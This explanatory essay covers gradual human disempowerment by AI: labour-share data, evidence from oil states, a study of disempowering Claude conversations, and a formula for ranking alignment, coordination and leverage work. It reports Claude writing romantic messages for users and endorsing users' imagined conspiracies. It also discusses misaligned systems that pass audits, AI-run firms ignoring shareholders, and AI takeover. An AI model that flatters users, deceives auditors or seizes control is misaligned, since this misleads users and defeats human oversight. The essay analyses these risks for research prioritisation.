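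Owners may also lose control while they still own everything. Shareholders already know far less about a company than its managers do, and someone who owns a tiny piece of a thousand companies has little reason to study any of them. Millidge expects this gap in knowledge to grow much wider when AI runs the companies, because the AI will be faster and better informed than the people overseeing it. He thinks humans could permanently lose practical control long before they stop being the legal owners. Honest AI advisers would help a good deal, since a shareholder could have one read every contract her companies sign.

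Commenters disagreed about what happened to the aristocrats. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another asked about the French royals and the Qing dynasty, who are left out if one looks only at the survivors. Millidge thinks many descendants of aristocrats live no worse than they would have without industrialisation, and often better, because they have modern medicine and travel. Similarly, he expects people in an AI economy to live much better than they do now, while their share of it shrinks towards zero.

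The comparison with industrialisation is fairly good evidence that owning the old economy doesn't guarantee control of the new one. But industrialists and workers wanted power for themselves and could demand it because the new economy needed them, whereas machines that want nothing for themselves would not demand it.

Millidge also expects human political power to last longer than economic power, because states have been growing stronger and more generous to people who don't work. Kulveit and colleagues expect the opposite from a state that no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes. Without a state that protects property and collects taxes, steps 3 and 4 of the optimistic argument both fail.

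### Evidence from oil states

Rentier states rely largely on income from natural resources, which they can collect without much help from most of their citizens. If governments serve their citizens because they need them, rentier states should be less democratic than others. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether they are, and whether oil is the reason.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, found that resource wealth does not generally make countries less democratic. They suspected that earlier studies had blamed resources for the effects of other causes. A country with weak institutions, for example, might fail to develop other industries and so end up both authoritarian and dependent on oil. To get around this, they compared countries with their own past, using data from as far back as 1800. Among 53 countries that relied on resources,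 they judged that greater resource wealth went with less democracy in only eight and more democracy in 19, and they saw no clear pattern in the other 26. Many of their statistical tests even suggested that resource wealth helped democracy.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data, for 163 countries from 1800 to 2006. They found that the resource-rich countries had become more democratic over time, but that countries without oil had moved further and faster. Haber and Menaldo's study of the 53 countries had no comparison group, so it could not show that resource wealth did no harm to democracy.

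The other problem was that for most of those two centuries, governments didn't get the oil money. No country produced much oil before 1918, and until the late 1960s a handful of international companies kept most of the profits from oil outside the West. Then governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. According to one study that Andersen and Ross cite, this raised governments' share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. The yearly chance that a country would become democratic shows a clear change afterwards:

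| Yearly oil income per person | 1940–1980 | 1981–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $100 | 1.67% | 3.70% |
| Over $100 | 1.74% | 1.56% |
| Up to $500 | 1.66% | 3.51% |
| Over $500 | 1.90% | 0.74% |

These are large differences over a couple of decades. At 3.70% a year, a country has a 56% chance of becoming democratic within 22 years, compared with 29% at 1.56% a year and 15% at 0.74%.

Oil's effect on democracy looks smaller once Andersen and Ross control for other differences between countries and for worldwide trends. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score, on a scale from 0 to 100, by about one point over five years if oil's effect changed in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it changed in 1984. In one version of their model, the harmful effect is statistically significant only if the change came in 1982 or later. Oil explains at most 0.34% of the changes in democracy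 within countries since 1945, or perhaps 3% among oil producers after 1984.

More statistical comparisons between countries may not settle the matter. In *Politics of the resource curse*, Ross writes that researchers have analysed datasets with one observation per country and year to the point of diminishing returns, and perhaps beyond it. He finds studies of regions within a country more promising, because the data are often better and it is easier to tell cause from effect.

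Andersen and Ross have the better of this argument, because they can explain why Haber and Menaldo found nothing.

But their result concerns authoritarian countries that failed to become democratic. They note that other studies find no average effect of oil on existing democracies. Norway, for example, was a democracy before it found oil and still is one.

This limits what we can infer about AI from oil. The leading AI companies are based in the United States, which is a democracy, so the closest precedent is Norway, which is reassuring. People in authoritarian countries have more to worry about, because a government with AI revenue might resist pressure for reform as oil states did after the 1970s.

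But even Norway's experience doesn't show what full automation would do, because, as Drago and Laine point out, an oil state still needs people to run it. The sums could also be far larger with AI. A tax that paid every American $19,000 would raise several times the $2,618 per person in Andersen and Ross's example, and nobody knows whether the effect would grow in proportion.

The history of nationalisation suggests that it matters who collects the money. AI profits now go mostly to companies, as oil profits did before the 1970s. A government that taxed AI profits heavily enough to replace everyone's wages would have finances much like an oil state's. Countries with no large AI companies might lose their tax revenue from wages and have few AI profits to tax instead.

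### What the labour figures measure

American employees received 49.6% of gross domestic income in pay and benefits in the third quarter of 2026. According to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the first year in which their share is below half since records began in 1929.

Employees' pay can rise even when their share of income falls. If total income rises from 100 to 110 while their share falls from 51% to 49.6%, their pay rises by 7%. International Business Times explains that profits have been growing considerably faster than pay.

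The decline also began long before AI could replace many workers, so AI can't have started it, though it may be speeding it up. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a different measure of labour's share, which is also at a record low (*Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). That measure stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and started falling in 2001, according to a speech by Barr of the Federal Reserve, reported in EconoTimes (*US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026).

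Both figures show how income divides between work and ownership, not who has political influence. Many workers also own shares through their pensions. If the labour share fell, a government could tax profits and improve schools, or it could ignore the people who lost out, and the figure would be the same either way.

The evidence on jobs points more directly at AI. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. The report estimates that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than it would have if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

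The researchers found that companies had stopped hiring people but mostly weren't laying them off. They cautioned that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Its size also depends on whether the earlier growth would have continued. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed across the whole economy.

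*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) provides stronger evidence that AI is involved. It uses monthly records through September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to less exposed ones, even after allowing for company-wide changes. Employment of experienced workers in exposed occupations stayed stable. The losses were concentrated where AI automates work rather than helping people do it, and the pattern also held outside technology firms.

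A graduate who can't find a job has less bargaining power with employers, but she still has a vote, and politicians may give her more attention for a while. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants the government to spend revenue from AI on jobs in care, education and public services. He prefers this to cash payments because workers with several job offers can demand better conditions. These jobs would preserve some leverage that cash payments wouldn't, but only while governments are willing to fund them.

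### Disempowerment in conversations with AI

People could also lose influence by letting AI think for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. David Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas worked on both this study and the gradual disempowerment paper.

Under one definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that she has false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really hers, or acts against her own values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, since someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has GPS still gets where she wants to go. But a resident who cares about a forest would be disempowered if she asked AI to write her comment on a plan to clear it and then sent one that didn't express her view.

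A small Claude model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest for severity. Over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. Since a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. They separately looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user who came back and said she regretted sending a message Claude had written.

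| What they measured | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

The last two rows amount to roughly 720 and 270 conversations in the sample. Sharma and colleagues consider those rates a likely lower bound, because people who regret following advice don't always return to say so. At 100 million conversations a day, even a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations daily.

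Moderate or severe potential was much more common in conversations about personal subjects. It appeared in about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those about society and culture or health, but in under 1% of those about software. In some cases, Claude wrote dozens of romantic messages for a user to send word for word. In others, it agreed with users who imagined conspiracies against them.

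The problem may be growing. Moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users chose to rate, although the kind of people who left ratings may have changed. Users also gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. This supports Byrnes's worry that people may prefer assistants that don't make them wiser, and it gives companies a commercial reason to build such assistants.

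The study provides much less evidence about whether people are losing political influence. It covers one company's consumer product for one week, and each rating is based on a single conversation. If an assistant accurately told a voter how her government was ignoring her, the conversation would count as harmless. Sharma and colleagues distinguish what they measured from gradual disempowerment, which they describe as more permanent, structural and pervasive.

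### Observations that would separate the two views

Both sides expect labour's share of income to fall, so a further fall won't settle their disagreement. They differ about what governments and companies will do afterwards:

| What happens | If ownership and votes are enough | If institutions serve people only because they need them |
|---|---|---|
| Tax revenue shifts from wages to AI profits and keeps growing | Spending on public services keeps up | Services decline even though there is money for them |
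| Voters elect a party that promises a larger state income | The payment rises | The government delays it or finds a way around it |
| Shareholders ask an automated company for more of its profits | The company pays | It keeps reinvesting against their wishes |
| People protest after AI has taken over their work | The government still makes concessions | It waits for them to give up |

The first row is probably the most useful, because governments already publish most of the figures. It matters that revenue keeps growing, because if services decline after AI companies move their profits abroad, the government may still want to serve its citizens but be unable to afford it. Researchers would also need a comparison group, which the study of 53 resource-rich countries lacked. They could compare regions where AI profits replace wage taxes early with similar regions where this happens later.

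Retired people provide a partial test. Many of them do no paid work and live on state payments, yet governments in rich democracies find it very hard to cut pensions. This favours the optimists, since pensioners' votes seem to protect them even without much economic leverage. But pensioners have two advantages that a generation that had never worked would lack. They live among workers who expect to retire one day and will defend pensions for their own sake, and they paid taxes for decades, which makes their claim harder to dismiss.

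Good public services during a boom would be weak evidence that people still have influence, because a government with plenty of money can afford to be generous to people it doesn't need. A budget crisis would be a better test, because the government would have to choose between cutting payments to its citizens and raising taxes on the AI companies that fund it.

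## How different beliefs produce different rankings

No government has yet faced a budget crisis in an economy that runs without human labour, and most of the other tests that could settle these disagreements are also years away. Funders and researchers have to decide what to work on anyway. A simple formula shows how their beliefs turn into a ranking:

marginal value of an intervention = sum over failure paths of (probability of the path) × (fraction of it removed by one more unit of work)

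A failure path is one route to catastrophe. A unit of work can be any amount, such as a hundred researchers working for a year, as long as it is the same for every intervention.

### The same probabilities, two rankings

Critch's 2021 estimates fit this formula. He put the chance of a race to the bottom between cultures that ends in extinction at 10% or more, and the chance of a unipolar takeover (by a single power) at about 3% or less. He stated these figures as prices at which he would buy a bet on the first outcome and sell a bet on the second. Both estimates would have been much higher about three years earlier, before computer scientists became more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments put more pressure on technology companies, the changes he credited for lowering them.

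The other numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a unit of alignment work removes 1% of the takeover risk, while a unit of coordination work removes 0.2% of the takeover risk and 0.5% of the race risk. The ranking then depends on how much alignment does about the race:

| One unit of work | Takeover risk removed | Race risk removed | Total, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, if it removes 1% of race risk | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
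| Alignment, if it removes 0.1% of race risk | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Coordination | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.056 |

Two people who agree about how likely each catastrophe is could still rank the interventions differently. One who agrees with Christiano that aligned systems would warn their owners and help them stop the race might choose the first row, while one who agrees with Critch that the boards would hear the warning and carry on might choose the second, which puts coordination first. The two interventions tie when alignment removes 0.26% of the race risk, and nobody can estimate that fraction precisely enough to say whether it is above or below that threshold.

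Probabilities can change the ranking too. If alignment does little about the race, as in the second row, coordination ranks higher only when a race is more than twice as likely as a takeover. In Critch's 2021 figures, the ratio is more than three. In his 2024 figures, 50% for the slow route and 35% for losing control of an early AGI system, it is only 1.4, so alignment would score 0.40 and coordination 0.32. A much higher estimate of the slow danger therefore needn't favour working on it, though the two pairs of estimates don't describe quite the same events, so this doesn't mean Critch should have changed his mind.

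A race can also go better than Critch fears. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* mentions policy research on cases where competition raised safety standards or left them somewhere in the middle, with results that varied by industry. Someone who expects competition among AI companies to have either effect would have reason to lower the 10%.

The ranking also depends on how people sort catastrophes into paths. Shulman thought that misaligned systems from several companies or countries might rebel together. Alignment research would do a great deal to prevent this, even though it would not be a unipolar takeover. If Critch's 10% includes many cases like this, the first row of the table is closer to the truth.

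### Human leverage as a remedy or a stopgap

Suppose a unit of work on preserving human leverage does nothing to prevent a sudden takeover, but removes 0.8% of the race risk if the protections last. It scores 0.08, which is higher than coordination's score and also higher than alignment's score in the less favourable case. One such lasting protection might be a public fund that pays every citizen and that no later government can raid.

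A wage subsidy that becomes unaffordable after ten years only delays the race. It prevents a catastrophe only if somebody uses those years to fix the underlying problem. If the chance of that is one in four, leverage scores 0.02 and comes last. It would rank above coordination only if the chance were above 70%. Kulveit and colleagues expect most limits on AI to be stopgaps, so the value of those limits depends heavily on whether other people are working on a treaty or a better form of government in the meantime.

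Davidson guesses that extreme power concentration is ten times as likely as aligned AI disempowering all humans. Someone who agrees would want to add another path for human power grabs. If that path has a 5% probability, and a unit of work on auditing for hidden loyalties removes 1% of that risk and 1% of the takeover risk, auditing also scores 0.08.

So far the formula treats every catastrophe as equally bad. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, which people might survive in comfort. Someone who considers comfortable disempowerment a tenth as bad as extinction should weight that path by 0.1. One reason 80,000 Hours lists for giving gradual disempowerment a lower priority is that a future run by AI might be good, or nearly as good as the alternatives.

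### Work that companies may do anyway

As a field grows, each additional unit of work usually removes a smaller fraction of the risk, because the first researchers take the easiest problems. Critch's ranking therefore depends heavily on his claim that companies will pay for alignment themselves.

Christiano agreed that many people would eventually work on alignment, but gave four reasons to start early. Few people were working on it in 2021, so each newcomer made a large proportional difference. Fields are hard to expand quickly, so people who start early can make later investment more productive. AI might advance too fast for anyone to solve the problem at the last minute. Finally, customers might be happy with misaligned systems that passed every audit and seemed to do a good job, so companies could lose interest in alignment before their systems were safe.

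The first of these reasons is weaker than it was, because the field has grown. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis* estimates that the equivalent of 300 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety in 2022, and 100 on related policy, governance and advocacy. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts the figures for September 2025 at about 600 and 500. The last reason doesn't depend on the size of the field, because a company can employ hundreds of alignment researchers and still have them work mostly on failures that customers notice.

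Governance staff increased fivefold in those three years while technical staff doubled, so governance as a whole is much less neglected than when Critch made his argument. But some of the subjects closest to agentless failure still have very few people working on them. The 2025 count lists two groups under multi-agent alignment, with 11 people in total, and one group of two people studying lock-in, the risk that some arrangement of power or values becomes permanent. The research group that led the gradual disempowerment paper has five people.

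If every doubling of a field's staff achieved the same amount, adding one person to a field of 11 would achieve about 55 times as much as adding one to a field of 600. The real difference is surely much smaller, because a newcomer to a large field can join a team with a well-defined problem, while a newcomer to a tiny one may spend a year working out what to do. The counts are also rough, since they rely on team web pages, LinkedIn and published research. One commenter said that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 in the table.

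Power concentration may be similarly neglected. *Extreme power concentration* says that far too few people work on it and names only three organisations that do: Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI. The claim comes from someone at EuroSafeAI, who has an interest in attracting people to the subject, but it is consistent with the 2025 staff count, which put Forethought at eight people and Formation Research at two.

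Funding is harder to divide by subject. Manifund (2026) found that the main AI fund of Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, listed 189 grants worth $324.3 million in 2025 and 75 worth $240.6 million so far in 2026. The database leaves out some very large grants, including one for $160 million announced in July 2026. Coefficient Giving said it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building the field, but readers can't tell from that total how much went to alignment and how much to anything that would help rival companies cooperate.

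Extra money may also achieve less than it seems, because a subject with a dozen researchers is probably shorter of people than of money. Redwood Research had 10 staff in the 2025 count and has since received a grant of more than $70 million over two years. It could spend some of that on computing, but to use the rest it would have to find many more capable people.

### How much time there is

An intervention that comes too late removes no risk. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, 59 people working on existential risk estimated in February 2026 when the chance of AGI would reach 50%. The survey defined AGI as AI able to do over 90% of 2025's jobs better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2033. Suppose a treaty takes seven years to negotiate and is useless if AGI arrives first. Someone who accepts the 2033 estimate should halve the treaty's score,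 from 0.056 to about 0.028, which ranks the treaty below alignment research that will be ready in two years. A domestic law that Congress could pass next spring would keep its full score.

Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards spending less. The latter group may have thought that with more time, someone would solve alignment anyway.

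The ranking depends on how quickly AI improves as well as when it arrives. A participant in the 2021 debate argued that slow progress makes a takeover by a single AI system much less likely but a production web only a little less likely. Their reason was that slow progress gives people more chances to catch a dangerous system. If slow progress cut the takeover risk from 3% to 1% and the race risk from 10% to 8%, coordination's lead over alignment in the less favourable case would grow from 0.016 (0.056 against 0.04) to 0.024 (0.042 against 0.018).

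Estimates also differ in whether they count losses that people could reverse. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing decisions to AI isn't permanent disempowerment if people can still replace the AI and change the rules. One commenter on the gradual disempowerment paper put the combined chance of extreme power concentration, the loss of democracy and something like gradual disempowerment at around 40%. If people would recover from three in four of those outcomes, the chance of a permanent catastrophe from them would be only about 10%. Critch's 10% estimate needs no such reduction, because the race he describes ends in extinction.

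Interventions can be hard to reverse too. A funder can end a disappointing research programme after a year, but a government may be stuck with a badly designed agency for decades. This is a reason to test regulations on a small scale where possible. But constitutional protections for human leverage are useful partly because a future government would struggle to remove them.

### When either remedy would be enough

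The researcher Rohin Shah reviewed Critch's and Christiano's stories together. He thought each story required both an alignment failure and a coordination failure, so preventing either would be enough to avoid the outcome, and Critch agreed.

A catastrophe that needs both failures calls for a different strategy from one that needs only one. Suppose each failure has a 50% chance of happening, independently of the other, and there is enough money to take 20 percentage points off one of them or 10 off each:

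| How the money is spent | Risk if both failures are needed | Risk if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Not spent | 25% | 75% |
| All on one failure | 15% | 65% |
| Half on each | 16% | 64% |

How the money is divided hardly matters if every percentage point of risk removed costs the same, but the second 10 points on a problem usually cost more than the first. If they cost three times as much, spending everything on one failure removes only about 13 points and leaves a risk of 18% or 68%. Splitting the money is then better in both cases. The main reasons for a mixed portfolio are therefore diminishing returns and the fact that nobody knows which problem will be easier.

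The difference is much larger if somebody solves one problem completely. If Shah is right, solving alignment removes the whole risk. If a coordination failure is enough to cause catastrophe by itself, as Kulveit believes, solving alignment still leaves a 50% chance of catastrophe. Someone who agrees with Shah can reasonably put most of their effort into whichever problem looks more solvable, while someone who agrees with Kulveit needs progress on both.

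Even Shah's argument covers only catastrophes like the ones in those two stories. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that blocking an essential step in one path reduces the risk from that path, but that other paths, and weaknesses that several paths share, still need to be examined. For example, honest AI might have saved the shareholders in the production web but still have obeyed a president planning a coup.

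### Choosing for one person

Shah slightly preferred alignment, but he thought interest in the subject mattered more for any one person. After several conversations with Critch, he no longer thought it was very important which was better on the margin.

The illustrative scores support him, because coordination's 0.056 is only 1.4 times alignment's 0.04, and a researcher could easily be twice as productive in one field as in the other. A mathematician who loves machine learning and dislikes meetings should probably work on alignment even if she accepts all of Critch's numbers. 80,000 Hours thinks gradual disempowerment may particularly suit people with backgrounds in philosophy, history, economics, sociology or political science, as well as machine learning. It considers the best interventions unclear, so it mostly recommends research to people who want to help, and suggests that others build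 experience in AI governance in the meantime.

A funder can't settle the question this way, because it can support people who suit either field. If it has $100 million to allocate, even a 40% difference in value is worth some effort to detect.

### When one remedy makes another problem worse

Alignment could make the race worse by making companies confident enough to hand over more decisions to AI. A hospital that trusts its AI not to lie might stop employing managers who could run it without the AI. Suppose a unit of alignment work removes 1% of the takeover risk but adds 0.2% to the race risk. Its total risk reduction falls to 0.01 percentage points, and if it adds more than 0.3% to the race risk, it does more harm than good.

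Coordination has a similar drawback. Christiano observed that people who cooperate better can deal with more problems, but they also bring many future problems forward, since human activity causes most of them. Two companies that learn to trust each other may build a more powerful model together. Christiano thought that making people's beliefs more accurate had a better balance of benefits and risks. Critch agreed but warned that some beliefs become true because people hold them. A company that correctly learns that its rivals expect cheating may decide to cheat first.

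Regulation could also concentrate power. If a regulator let only three companies train the most capable models, it would have fewer companies to inspect, and those companies could agree more easily. But a president who wanted exclusive access to the best AI would also have only three chief executives to threaten. If each unit of coordination work increases a 5% risk of human power grabs by a relative 0.5%, coordination's score drops from 0.056 to 0.031, below alignment's 0.04. The added risk depends largely on how legislators write the law. They could give courts and opposition parties access to the same models, or let the regulator stop a company's system but not take control of it.

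Protecting jobs can slow useful AI work, including work that reduces the other risks, such as finding weaknesses in software or testing alignment methods. A narrower rule could protect only the jobs in which people's ability to refuse matters most, such as those of soldiers and judges.

Some interventions have helpful side effects. Alignment tools that make check-ins easier also help regulators, and a slower rollout gives alignment researchers more time. The value of a portfolio is therefore not just the sum of its interventions' individual scores.

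### What researchers believe

The *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* is dated, but it shows how much researchers disagreed just before Critch's post. In August 2020, 75 safety and governance researchers assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely different scenarios were to have caused it. The five named scenarios, which included a hostile superintelligence, war and deliberate misuse, each got a median estimate between 10% and 12.5%, and "other scenarios" got 20%. But for every scenario, at least one respondent put the probability at 70% or more. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

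For the superintelligence scenario, the middle half of answers ran from 5% to 20%. Using 20% instead of 5% in the formula quadruples the estimated value of work on that scenario. The two figures for how much alignment helps with the race, 0.1% and 1%, differ tenfold. If those illustrative figures are realistic, researchers could learn more by studying what interventions achieve than by refining their estimates of how likely each scenario is.

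More recently, for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts compared 24 kinds of risk over the five years to 2030. They expected competitive dynamics and the centralisation of power to be among the five causing the most severe harm. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies took no further measures. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, which is far short of extinction, so these figures can't replace Critch's. They also can't be added together, because the same cyberattack could count as a dangerous capability, a weapon and a result of competition.

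The experts also estimated the chance of catastrophe if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective measures. For power centralisation, their estimate stayed above 10%. MIT did not list competitive dynamics among the risks that stayed above that level, which suggests that the experts thought such measures could help reduce it. If two risks are equally severe, it may be better to work next on the one that is easier to reduce.

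In the February 2026 survey, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted to put more resources into preventing AI-enabled human takeover. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), preventing human takeover averaged +0.78, while preventing misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14. Respondents could also choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, governance, corporate advocacy and relations between China and the United States ranked highest. Technical safety research ranked tenth of 14, with 15% of respondents choosing it.

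Kulveit objected in the comments that the organisers had invited people with similar views, and that widely read memos circulated before the event had promoted work on human takeovers. He guessed the group represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organiser accepted there was some effect but thought many people had probably answered before reading the memos.

Kulveit also thought the question was confusing. Some respondents may have imagined the whole field growing and asked for more of everything. Others may have imagined a fixed budget, where more money for preventing coups meant less for something else. Someone imagining a fixed budget could have voted to spend less on misaligned AI while still believing it was the greatest danger.
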